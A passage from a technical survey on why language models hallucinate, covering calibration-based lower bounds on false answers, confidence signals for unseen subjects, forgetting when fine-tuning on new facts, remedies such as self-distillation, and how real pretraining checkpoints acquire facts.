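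They also suggest, without testing it, that the confidence gap between known and unseen people would narrow if the number of people grew but the number of hidden units did not. Names would then lie closer together in the memory and be harder to tell apart. The table shows a similar effect, since crosstalk grows with the square root of *S* while the strength of each stored fact stays the same.

They found that gradually increasing the population during training did not significantly change the confidence measures. This may not count against this idea, because a model can adjust its weights as the population grows. A direct test would train the same network separately on, say, 16,000 and 256,000 people until it recalled known facts equally well, then compare its confidence on people who were not in the training data.

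### The statistical account

Other research explains false answers without assuming anything about how a network stores facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts, those that nobody could infer from the rest of the training data. This result does not depend on the transformer architecture and holds even if the training data contain no errors. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

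The argument compares generating answers with classifying them. Suppose someone shows the model a mixture of correct answers and random wrong ones, half of each, and accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The threshold is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible wrong answers. In the simplest case, with |*V*| valid answers, the model's rate of false answers satisfies

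$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err<sub>class</sub> is the classifier's error rate, and δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and how often those answers actually occur.

The model's error rate in the relation-only stage is close to this bound. If a question has eight possible capitals, one is correct and seven are wrong, so the threshold is 1/7. The model gives each capital a probability of 1/8, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the correct answers, which gives an error rate of one half. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound therefore implies that at least 1 − 1/7 ≈ 86% of the model's answers are false, and the actual figure is 87.5%.

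Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should keep δ small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this factor has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment has not yet reached a minimum. GPT-4 fits this pattern in one respect, since the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

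For arbitrary facts, the result takes a simpler form. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. It estimates how often new questions will concern facts that the training data did not contain, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If the training set has *N* examples, then with 99% probability

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

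where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The correction terms matter for small datasets. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only 8%, while with 100 million it is 18%. *Innovation* (2026) states the earlier result in similar terms: under calibration, the rate of hallucination is approximately the probability of facts missing from the training data.

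This account explains guesses about rare facts, but not the false answers in the biography experiments. Each person appears about 32 times, so almost no question is a singleton and the lower bound is vacuous. During the plateau, the model gets nearly every person wrong because it hasn't yet learned facts that appear repeatedly in the data. The account also doesn't explain overconfidence on held-out people, because the argument for a small δ concerns the distribution that the training data is drawn from, which doesn't include those people.

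### Saying "I don't know"

A calibrated model can stop guessing after further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer questions from a fixed database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would not be calibrated in their sense, because it would not reproduce the distribution of its training text.

They blame the persistence of hallucination partly on grading. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*.

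This would work well for a calibrated relation-only model. With a target of 50%, guessing one of eight capitals has an expected score of 1/8 − 7/8 = −0.75, so abstaining is better, and the model can tell because it gives each capital a probability of only 1/8. It would not be enough for an overconfident model, which first needs a more accurate estimate of what it knows. If a model gives 95% probability to a random capital for an unknown country, it will answer even with a target of 90%, where the expected score is −7.75.

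### Whether limited memory forces overconfidence

Memory limits could in principle prevent a model from having such a measure. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats a language model as a membership tester that has to distinguish a random set of true statements from a much larger set of false but plausible ones. The paper calculates the minimum memory per fact from how different the model's confidence scores are for facts and non-facts.

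For a tester that accepts every fact and a fraction β of the non-facts, the formula gives log₂(1/β) bits per fact. Accepting only one non-fact in 1,000 therefore takes about 10 bits per fact. A model with less memory must either accept more non-facts or reject some facts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* proves that if the information per fact stays bounded and the model still recognises a fixed share of the facts, its rate of false acceptance cannot approach zero as facts become rare among plausible statements.

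Under this argument, unlike the singleton argument, a model can produce confident falsehoods even when the training data contain every fact many times. But a shortage of memory is unlikely to explain the result of Zucchet and colleagues. Storing the attributes of 64,000 people takes about 3.8 million bits, and recognising the people at 10 bits each would add 0.6 million. At only 1 bit per weight, the model's 44 million weights would hold ten times that total. A more likely reason is that pretraining contains no questions about unfamiliar people, so the model is never rewarded for recognising that someone is unfamiliar.

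### Distance to stored facts

The lower confidence on unseen people suggests that a network's internal state may contain more information than its answers do about whether it has learned a fact. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) tested this in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* with 1,600 invented identifiers, each with a random five-digit code. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, to recall the codes. The model refused to answer questions about unfamiliar identifiers without an adapter, but confidently made up codes for them with one.

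The researchers then looked for a signal that separates recall from invention:

1. For each trained identifier, they recorded the model's final-layer vector just before the first digit of the code, and averaged it over several wordings of the question.
2. For a new question, they measured the distance from the model's vector to the nearest of these averages.
3. They compared this distance with the entropy of the model's output as a way of detecting false answers.

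They repeated the test on 196 ordinary questions about capitals, languages and continents, using the original model without an adapter. This time they built the averages from the 149 facts that the model answered correctly.

| Questions | Average output entropy | Average distance to nearest stored vector |
|---|---|---|
| Trained identifiers | 0.00 | 22 |
| Unseen identifiers | 0.38 | 133 |
| Ordinary facts, answered correctly | 2.16 | 45 |
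| Ordinary facts, answered wrongly | 2.56 | 88 |

Distance separated known identifiers from unseen ones perfectly. Entropy also did well. In random pairs of one known and one unseen identifier, the unseen one had higher entropy 98% of the time. But about 13% of the invented codes had almost no entropy, so an entropy threshold strict enough to catch them all would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers.

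Liang and colleagues also report perfect separation on ordinary facts, but this evidence is much weaker than that result suggests. They built the stored vectors from the correctly answered questions, so those questions were bound to lie close to a stored vector, while the wrongly answered ones had no vector of their own. When they built the stored vectors only from capitals and tested on languages, distance ranked right and wrong answers correctly in 17% of pairs, which is worse than chance. On continents, it did about as well as chance.

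The near-perfect separation for identifiers comes from training with 53 different question templates. For adapters that changed the feed-forward layers, training with a single template made distance no better than chance at 400 or more identifiers. The method also requires a list of what the model knows, and anyone with that list could check it directly. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate the distance without the list. At a setting that caught all the invented codes, the network kept 58.5% of the correct answers, compared with 5% for entropy in the same experiment.

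Their findings only partly fit the crosstalk account. When an invented code matched one the model had memorised, it belonged to the nearest stored identifier only about 16% of the time. Crosstalk from many stored facts could produce this pattern, since the strongest answer need not come from the closest fact. Liang and colleagues instead attribute most matches to the output layer, which they say tends to produce trained codes wherever the internal vector lies.

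They also trained small feed-forward networks to memorise 500 associations. As the width grew from 16 to 256 units, the share of unseen inputs that the networks answered with high confidence rose from 52% to 99%. This seems to contradict the crosstalk formula, in which more dimensions mean less noise, but wider networks may also develop larger scores, which corresponds to a larger *b*. The experiment is also a poor model of the biographies, because at every width the networks were more confident about unseen inputs than about known ones, and the widest got only 55% of the known ones right.

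Larger language models showed a similar trend on 1,500 trivia questions. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights gave 1,234 wrong answers, of which 0.3%, or about four, had almost no entropy. The version with 14 billion weights gave only 480 wrong answers, but 21% of these, or about 100, were that confident. All the models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the trend could come from pretraining or from later training. The questions were not limited to subjects missing from the training data, so some confident errors may concern facts the models had seen but learned badly.

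## Why fine-tuning on new facts is slow and damages old ones

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, often questions with answers. One use is to teach the model facts that its original training text lacked. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned unknown facts slowly and, as they did so, began to give wrong answers about facts they had known before.

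Later work has confirmed this on newer models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) recreated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers tested the model 20 times on each question, with different examples in the prompt, and kept only the facts it got right every time or not at all. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts.

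In the first one or two epochs (passes over the data), the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed at about 96% in a run without unknown facts, so the new facts caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, accuracy fell to about 85%, compared with at least 95% in runs without unknown facts. Accuracy fell further on facts the small model had learned less securely, from 64% to 43%.

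Kaplan and colleagues call an error a hallucination if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Hallucination in this sense is a form of forgetting, which is different from guessing based on the relation alone and from overconfidence about unseen subjects.

### Fine-tuning on new invented people

Zucchet and colleagues studied the same problem by training their standard model on biographies of 64,000 people, then fine-tuning it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. The model learned the new facts only after much longer fine-tuning.

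The loss on the original people rose to near the no-knowledge baseline, but accuracy stayed above zero. Confident errors raise the loss a lot, so a model can have a loss this high and still recall some facts.

The researchers then added replay by mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data. They varied how often an original person appeared relative to a new one. With 4,000 new people, 94% of the biographies would be about original people if everyone appeared equally often. Replay reduced the final damage and helped the model recover lost facts, but it did not prevent the initial drop.

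Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen did not cause the same damage. When the researchers took the model trained with 8,000 over-represented people and fine-tuned it on the 120,000 rarer ones, its accuracy on that group rose from around 50% to nearly 70%, without a rapid loss of other facts.

In another experiment, the model trained on several groups of people one after another. Later groups were easier to learn, probably because the attention patterns had improved. But forgetting became more severe, and it happened much faster than learning. At low learning rates, performance on an old group sometimes recovered after the initial drop, even though the model saw no more biographies of that group. Some of the lost facts must therefore have remained in the weights in a form the model temporarily could not use.

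### The same pattern without attention

Fine-tuning could cause the collapse by disrupting the attention patterns the model needs for recall or by overwriting associations in the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues tested the second possibility with a network that has no attention.

The network is a single feed-forward layer with 256 hidden units. Its inputs and outputs are random 64-dimensional vectors, and it has to assign each input one of 30 answers. The researchers trained it on 8,192 pairs, then fine-tuned it on new pairs for 4,000 steps. In one series of experiments they varied the number of new pairs. In a second, they used 128 new pairs and varied the amount of replay. The results resembled those of the language model, including the milder effect of fine-tuning on old pairs.

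Changes in a feed-forward memory are therefore enough to produce the pattern. But this network is much fuller than the biography model. Its 8,192 answers contain about 40,000 bits, stored in about 33,000 weights, or 1.2 bits per weight. At that density, new facts may have to displace old ones. The biography model stores less than 0.1 bits of attribute information per weight, so its collapse needs an explanation other than a lack of space.

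### How an update for one fact changes others

The linear associative memory, in which answer *y* has the score $u_y^\top We_x$ for subject *x*, provides one. To keep the formulas short, assume that the answer vectors are orthogonal and all vectors have length 1. For a new subject, let $p_y$ be the probability the model gives to answer *y*, and let $t_y$ be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. One gradient step of size η on the cross-entropy loss then changes the matrix by

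$$\Delta W=\eta\sum_y (t_y-p_y)\,u_y\,e_{\text{new}}^\top$$

This is the target minus the prediction, stored under the new subject's vector. The same change affects every old subject whose vector overlaps with the new one:

$$\Delta\,\text{score}_y(\text{old})=\eta\,(t_y-p_y)\,(e_{\text{new}}\cdot e_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the model learns that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece, and Bergadena's vector has an overlap of 0.3 with Milan's. For every nat the update adds to the score of Greece for Bergadena, it also adds 0.3 nats to the score of Greece for Milan. This side effect depends on the old fact only through the overlap. Training only on Bergadena provides no signal that the model's answer about Milan has become worse.

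A lower learning rate doesn't reduce the damage from learning a single new fact. Every update for that fact is stored under the same vector, so the total change in an old subject's scores is the overlap between the two subjects' vectors times the total change in the new subject's scores, however many steps training takes. If the model raises the right answer by 5 nats and the overlap is 0.1, the old subject's score for that answer changes by 0.5 nats, which is far too little to displace a confidently stored fact.

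Many new facts together can do much more damage. If 800 new facts are spread evenly over eight answers, 100 of them push towards each answer. If their overlaps have size 0.1 and random sign, the pushes add up to about 0.1 × 5 × √100 = 5 nats, ignoring interference among the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues derive the same update rule and extend it to random answer vectors in *d* dimensions. Let *m* be the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning and *S* the sum of the squared overlaps between an old subject and all the new ones. If the model takes one step for each new fact, then approximately

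$$P(\text{forget})\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

where *g* is a decreasing function. Less confident facts are therefore easier to lose, as the experiments also found. The formula relies on a Gaussian approximation, and the researchers use it only to predict which facts suffer more, not how much they suffer.

### What overconfidence adds

When fine-tuning begins, the model is already overconfident about the new people. Zucchet and colleagues argue that correcting this takes many steps, during which the model loses old knowledge. The update rule indicates roughly how much the overconfidence matters.

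The size of an update depends on the length of the error vector, $t-p$. If the model puts all its probability on one wrong answer, the vector has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so its length is √2, or about 1.41. If it spreads its probability evenly over eight answers, the entries are 7/8 for the right answer and −1/8 for each of the others, and the length is about 0.94. Overconfidence therefore makes the first update about 1.5 times as large. A perfectly calibrated model would still receive large updates, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the collapse.

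Overconfidence also makes the damage less random. In a linear memory, a confident guess about a new subject comes from its overlaps with stored subjects that share an answer. Correcting the guess lowers that answer's score for the stored subjects too, even though it is right for them.

The earlier example of an outer-product memory with 800 subjects, eight answers and 256 dimensions can show how large this effect is. Suppose the memory confidently guesses one answer for each of 4,000 new subjects, and training takes one very small step of size η for each of them. This has three effects:

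- Each new subject's own update raises the score of its right answer by about η.
- Random overlaps raise or lower the score of an old subject's right answer by about 1.8η.
- The correction of confident guesses lowers that score by a further 4.4η on average.

An old fact thus loses more in this pass than a new fact gains from its own update. The third effect would disappear if the model guessed evenly, and it does disappear once fine-tuning has removed the overconfidence. This matches the biography model, which loses old facts first and learns new ones later, although nobody has measured these contributions in a trained transformer.

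The same reasoning suggests why fine-tuning on rare but familiar people is safer. If pretraining had fully converged, the average update over all people in the training data would be zero, so the updates for rare people would cancel those for frequent people. The updates for frequent people are small because the model already predicts their attributes well, so the combined updates for rare people would be small too. This doesn't apply to completely new people, because they weren't in the pretraining data.

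### New names and random codes

If overlap causes the damage, new subjects that resemble known ones should do more harm than new subjects that don't. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with a single relation, the country a place is in. They made some new place names by combining parts of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee for others. The answers were real countries in both cases, and the questions were otherwise the same.

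The model learned all the new facts in every run. It lost 39 percentage points of accuracy on known places when the new facts used a million recombined names, and about 4 when they used a million random codes. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or with codes made little difference, which fits the prediction that the overlap between subjects determines which old facts the model forgets.

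The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two parts of the recombined names with pieces of random code. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine between the vectors of the new names and those of real cities in the last layer of the original model. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

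| New names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 |

These results count against two other explanations, that the model ran out of capacity and that fine-tuning mainly taught it to answer even when it didn't know. In either case, a million codes should damage old facts as much as a million names.

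The formula for forgetting does not fit all the numbers. Using the similarities in the table as overlaps makes *S* at least 28 times as large for a million codes as for 10,000 recombined names. The codes should then cause much more forgetting, but they caused less than half as much. One possible reason is that all the vectors share a component that raises every similarity, but the updates stored along it largely cancel when the new answers are evenly distributed. The network may also use the prefix "Loc_" to process the codes with separate hidden units, which a linear memory cannot do. The experiment is strong evidence that resemblance matters, but weaker evidence for this formula.

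### Whether fine-tuning weakens attention to names

Zucchet and colleagues also examined attention during fine-tuning on 4,000 new people. Attention to the names and the overall sharpness of the attention patterns barely changed. The researchers concluded that changes in attention could not be the main cause of the collapse.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, came to a different conclusion. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B four attributes of each of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of these people. In some runs, they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about people the model had never seen. The model's accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half, for example from 55% to 25% for birth years. The model also paid less attention to people's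 names when answering, and larger drops in attention went with larger drops in accuracy.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the experiments differ in both task and measurement:

| | Zucchet and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning text | Biographies, as in pretraining | Questions and answers, a new format |
| Attention compared with | The same model before fine-tuning | A model fine-tuned only on known facts |
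| Finding | Attention to names stays stable | Attention to names is lower |

Dang and colleagues found that training a model on known facts increases its attention to names. When they kept the output of the attention layers close to the original during this training, attention to names was 9% lower than after normal training. A model trained on new facts can therefore attend less to names than one trained on known facts, even if training did not reduce its attention to them.

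The error signal that passes back through an attention head suggests why known and unknown facts have different effects. In the notation used earlier for that signal, with *g* for the loss gradient at the head's output, one gradient step changes the attention score of token *i* in proportion to

$$-\alpha_i\,g^\top W_{OV}(x_i-\bar x)$$

This is positive if more attention to the token would make the right answer more probable. Attention to a known person's name increases because the name leads to the right answer. An unknown person's name leads to an arbitrary guess that is usually wrong, so attention tends to move elsewhere.

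In this account, facts that a model barely knows are also poor material for fine-tuning. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) analysed a closely related case in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, in which the value matrix of an attention layer stores the facts. Dang and colleagues list that paper among those that propose fine-tuning only on known facts.

### Testing which layers cause the damage

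Correlation between attention and accuracy doesn't show which one causes the other, so Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on new facts with a penalty on changes in the attention layers' output. The penalty substantially reduced the errors on the affected attribute and on questions about real people and places.

But an attention layer's output depends on the vectors it receives as well as on where it attends, so the penalty also limits changes in earlier feed-forward layers. Attention to names in the real-world questions also fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. A loss of attention to names therefore can't be the whole explanation.

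Kaplan and colleagues used a different intervention. They fine-tuned only some of the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and froze the rest.

| Weights trained | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |

Training the feed-forward layers alone reproduced both the learning and the forgetting. Training the attention layers alone taught the model the question format but almost no new facts. One appendix states that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, but this seems to be an error because it contradicts the tables in the main text and another appendix, which agree with each other.

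The result supports the view that the damage starts in the feed-forward layers. Attention patterns may also have changed, because attention scores depend on vectors that the feed-forward layers have changed. One could test this directly by giving the damaged model the attention patterns it had before fine-tuning. If its old answers came back, changes in attention would be a major cause of the damage.

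The attention-only run also shows that learning to use stored facts is much easier than storing new ones. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward layer already stores all the facts and stays frozen. The model sees two subjects with their answers, such as Einstein with Germany and Newton with England, and a third subject. It must work out the relation and supply the third answer.

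In the theorem, fine-tuning changes only how strongly the model attends to each position. The number of examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects, and in experiments eight were often enough. The proof requires the training data to include the hidden relation as an intermediate step. The model learns no new facts and cannot forget any, so the theorem explains the fast part of fine-tuning but not the damage.

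### Restoring known facts at the end of training

Dang and colleagues tried a remedy called KnownPatch, which resembles replay but depends on the order of the data. It trains the model on new facts first and a small set of known facts last. When known facts made up the final 20% of the data, accuracy on other known people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples worked less well, and even putting known facts in just the final 5% was clearly better than shuffling.

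KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the final set did not cover. The researchers see this as evidence that it restores attention to names instead of just repeating old facts. The overlap account could also explain this, because correcting one known fact changes the scores of similar ones. The researchers also found that harm spreads more between questions with similar wording than between questions with similar meaning, which fits either explanation.

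Training only on well-known facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it knows less well. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that their model rarely got right before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these facts fell from about 16% to 5% after training on well-known facts alone, but only to about 14% when the training included unknown facts. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to retrieve only facts it knew well, but they did not test this.

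### Self-distillation

A developer who wants to add new facts can't simply freeze the feed-forward layers. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions:

1. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format.
2. They saved a frozen copy of it, called the teacher.
3. They continued training on known and unknown facts, and added to the usual loss a KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the model's.

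The table compares this with methods that restrict the weights instead of the predictions, each at its best setting.

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights judged most important | 82.6% | 94.8% |
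| LoRA adapters | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting at little cost to new learning. The update rule suggests a reason. Ordinary cross-entropy training keeps raising the score of a right answer even when the model already prefers it, and every further change spreads to overlapping subjects. With self-distillation, the two parts of the loss balance earlier. If λ is the weight of the penalty and $p^{\text{teacher}}$ the teacher's prediction, the model's best prediction for a new fact, in the simplest version of the penalty, is

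$$p=\frac{t+\lambda\,p^{\text{teacher}}}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the right answer gets at least half the probability, which is usually enough for the model to output it, and the other answers keep their relative order. Kaplan and colleagues also used λ = 1, with a modified penalty that gives more weight to answers the teacher assigns higher probability. In a further test, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens was enough to reduce forgetting, while applying it to 76 random tokens didn't reduce it.

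They also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and replies in which facts appear only incidentally. Afterward, accuracy on known facts was 79.5% with standard fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when they trained only attention. The test had just 229 questions, so the gap between standard fine-tuning and self-distillation is about 13 answers. Self-distillation did not make the replies worse, but training only attention produced replies that were slightly less preferred.

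### Repeated learning and forgetting in continued pretraining

Developers can also teach new facts by continuing pretraining on ordinary text. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested this in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, using the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles related to 100 people and places, half with frequent names and half with rare ones. They trained LoRA adapters on three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion weights and asked ten questions about each person or place after every epoch.

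The loss on the articles fell steadily, but factual recall did not improve steadily. Models repeatedly learned facts about a person or place, lost them, and sometimes learned them again. These cycles occurred for frequent names, while the models learned little about many rare ones. In the smallest model, trained for 100 epochs on only the 100 main articles, recall peaked between epochs 3 and 5 and then collapsed.

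The cycles probably exaggerate how much knowledge comes and goes. A person or place counted as learned when the average score on its ten questions reached 60%, so a small change near this threshold could look like learning or forgetting. Training on articles could also lower scores by weakening a model's ability to follow the question format. Accuracy on unrelated reasoning and knowledge tests fell from the first epoch in most runs, which is consistent with a general effect of this kind.

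The models could use the new facts much better when the prompt included the right article. The average score for rare names was then 61% for OLMo 7B, 70% for Llama 3.1-8B and 58% for Llama 3.2-1B. The best checkpoints from continued pretraining reached only 42%, 47% and 33%.

Mousavi and colleagues also tried a KL penalty like the one in self-distillation. With the original model as the teacher and λ = 10, the penalty protected unrelated skills but almost stopped factual learning. The balance formula predicts this result: if the original model gives a new answer almost no probability, the penalty holds that probability at about 1/11, or 9%, however long training continues. With the previous epoch's model as the teacher and λ = 1, the probability can rise to 50% after one epoch and 75% after two. This version gave the most stable learning in their experiments, although it still lost some of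 the facts it had gained.

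## How far real pretraining follows the toy model

The order and speed of learning are easiest to study with invented data, but a few developers also release checkpoints of models trained on real text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the training text and many intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Researchers can therefore follow real facts through pretraining and check four predictions of the toy model:

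1. A model learns what type of answer a question requires before it learns the right answer, because relations have larger gradients than subjects.
2. It learns frequent facts before rare ones, because a subject's weights grow in proportion to its frequency.
3. It keeps a fact once it has learned it, as long as the training data stay the same. In the symmetric version of the toy model, the probability of the right answer never falls.
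4. It can use a fact in every task as soon as it has learned it, because there is only one set of weights in which to look it up.

The toy model's predictions about keeping facts and sharing them between tasks come mainly from two simplifications, orthogonal embeddings and questions without any wording. Even if both predictions are wrong, the model could still be right about the order of learning.

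### The right type of answer before the right answer

The evidence from real text is compatible with a relation-only stage, but there seems to be no published experiment that measures one directly.

The closest study is *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), which followed 160 facts through 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, taken between 20 billion and 838 billion training tokens. For 47 of the facts, the answer is a person's name, such as the director of *The Godfather*, and for the other 113 it is mostly a place. At each snapshot, the researchers checked whether the first token of the right answer was the model's top choice and whether it was among the ten most probable tokens.

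Top-choice accuracy first reached 80% after about 105 billion tokens for the location group and about 290 billion for names. From around 270 billion tokens, the right name was in the model's top ten much more often than it was the top choice. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model had already found a pool of suitable names and still had to learn to rank them correctly.

A model in the relation-only stage would also have such a pool, but its pool would be the same for every film. The top-ten measure can't show whether the pool changes from film to film. If a model ignores the subject and all *D* answers are equally likely, the right one is in its top ten with probability 10/*D*, which is 83% for a dozen sports but only 1% for a thousand film directors. The test counts only the first token, so common first names could raise the figure for directors. High top-ten accuracy could therefore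 come from common first names or from partial knowledge of the particular film, and only the common-names explanation would fit a relation-only stage.

A direct test would compare the model's predictions for many subjects of the same relation, much as Wang and colleagues did with invented people. OLMo-7B's public checkpoints would allow this test on real text, since they begin at initialisation and are about 2 billion tokens apart.

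Hakimi and colleagues also examined which parts of the network contributed to each predicted token. They classified a part as general if it contributed throughout the sentence, as relation-specific if it contributed to the answers for one relation, and as fact-specific if it contributed only to the answers for single facts. Over training, the number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-specific heads from 8 to 78, and fact-specific heads from 11 to 99.

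If individual heads followed the toy model's order, relation-specific heads should appear before fact-specific ones. These counts show no such order, because the first snapshot had about as many of one as the other, and both groups then grew by a similar factor. Fact-specific heads also changed the most. Of the heads that were fact-specific in either the last snapshot or the fully trained model, only 20% were fact-specific in both, though the two are almost two trillion training tokens apart.

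Most of the 32 feed-forward layers were general throughout. Many became relation-specific around the time accuracy passed 80%, but layers that specialised usually became general again. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may exaggerate this generality, because it treats each layer as one unit and applies a much higher threshold to it than to an attention head. A layer that stored thousands of facts in separate neurons would also count as general, so the result is weak evidence of where the facts are stored.

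### Choosing the more familiar name

Much larger models show a related order of learning in a different task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They tested each model at 26 checkpoints on nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions (for example, which country is larger and which is smaller).

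For every checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted the model's choice from how often each name had appeared in the training text so far, the order of the names in the question, and the true values. They then left out each factor in turn and measured how much worse the regression became.

At the first public checkpoint of the largest model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency mattered most in 15 of the 18 variants. The model tended to choose the more familiar name, even in eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller value, where that name is usually wrong. Later, it tended to choose by position in the question. For country areas, the true values began to matter after about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and about a trillion in the 13-billion-parameter model, but they never did in the two smaller models.

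Chan and colleagues also trained models with 163 million weights on altered data. When all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase was much weaker, so unequal frequencies caused most of that phase in these small models.

These results support the general idea that a model learns simple statistics before facts about individuals, but they are only an analogue of the relation-only stage. A model that picks the familiar name whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller country is ignoring the relation too. The toy model also has no counterpart to the position phase, because its positions are random. Comparing two areas requires more than recalling them, so a model could know both and still choose by position.

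When the researchers repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the 1-billion-parameter model, frequency already dominated within 200 steps for most of the nine comparisons. Even Luxembourg, one of the less common countries, appears 6.8 million times in OLMo-2's training text of about four trillion tokens, or roughly 3,000 times in every 2 billion tokens. A relation-only stage for countries could therefore be over before the first checkpoint after initialisation, so rarer subjects would be a better test.

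### Frequent facts before rare ones

This is the best-supported of the four predictions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its answer.

The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of correct recall was weak after 5,000 and 10,000 steps. It reached 0.95 after 30,000 steps (125 billion tokens) and was still 0.93 after 400,000. In English, the model recalled about 80% of the facts by step 50,000 and improved little after that.

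Liu and colleagues also used a frequency threshold to predict which facts the model would recall. The best threshold for English, 108 documents, gave the right prediction for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled about 80% of them, so always predicting recall would have been nearly as accurate, which makes the correlations better evidence than this classifier.

Other languages had many exceptions. In Arabic, for instance, the model correctly recalled 209 facts that were below the threshold for that language. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English. This transfer doesn't occur in the toy model, because a country's Arabic name would be a separate token with its own weights. A real network could map the Arabic and English names to similar vectors before it looks up the fact.

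Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) had more control over the data in *From Data to Knowledge*. They trained eight models with 172 to 432 million weights on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them at 42 points during training. For each fact, the models ranked complete statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is" followed by each possible city. At each point, the researchers also counted the sentences seen so far that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

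Accuracy at the end was between 79% and 89% for facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and between 26% and 33% for the rest. For the best model, their fitted curve gives the following chances of recall:

| Sentences with subject and answer | Fitted chance of recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |

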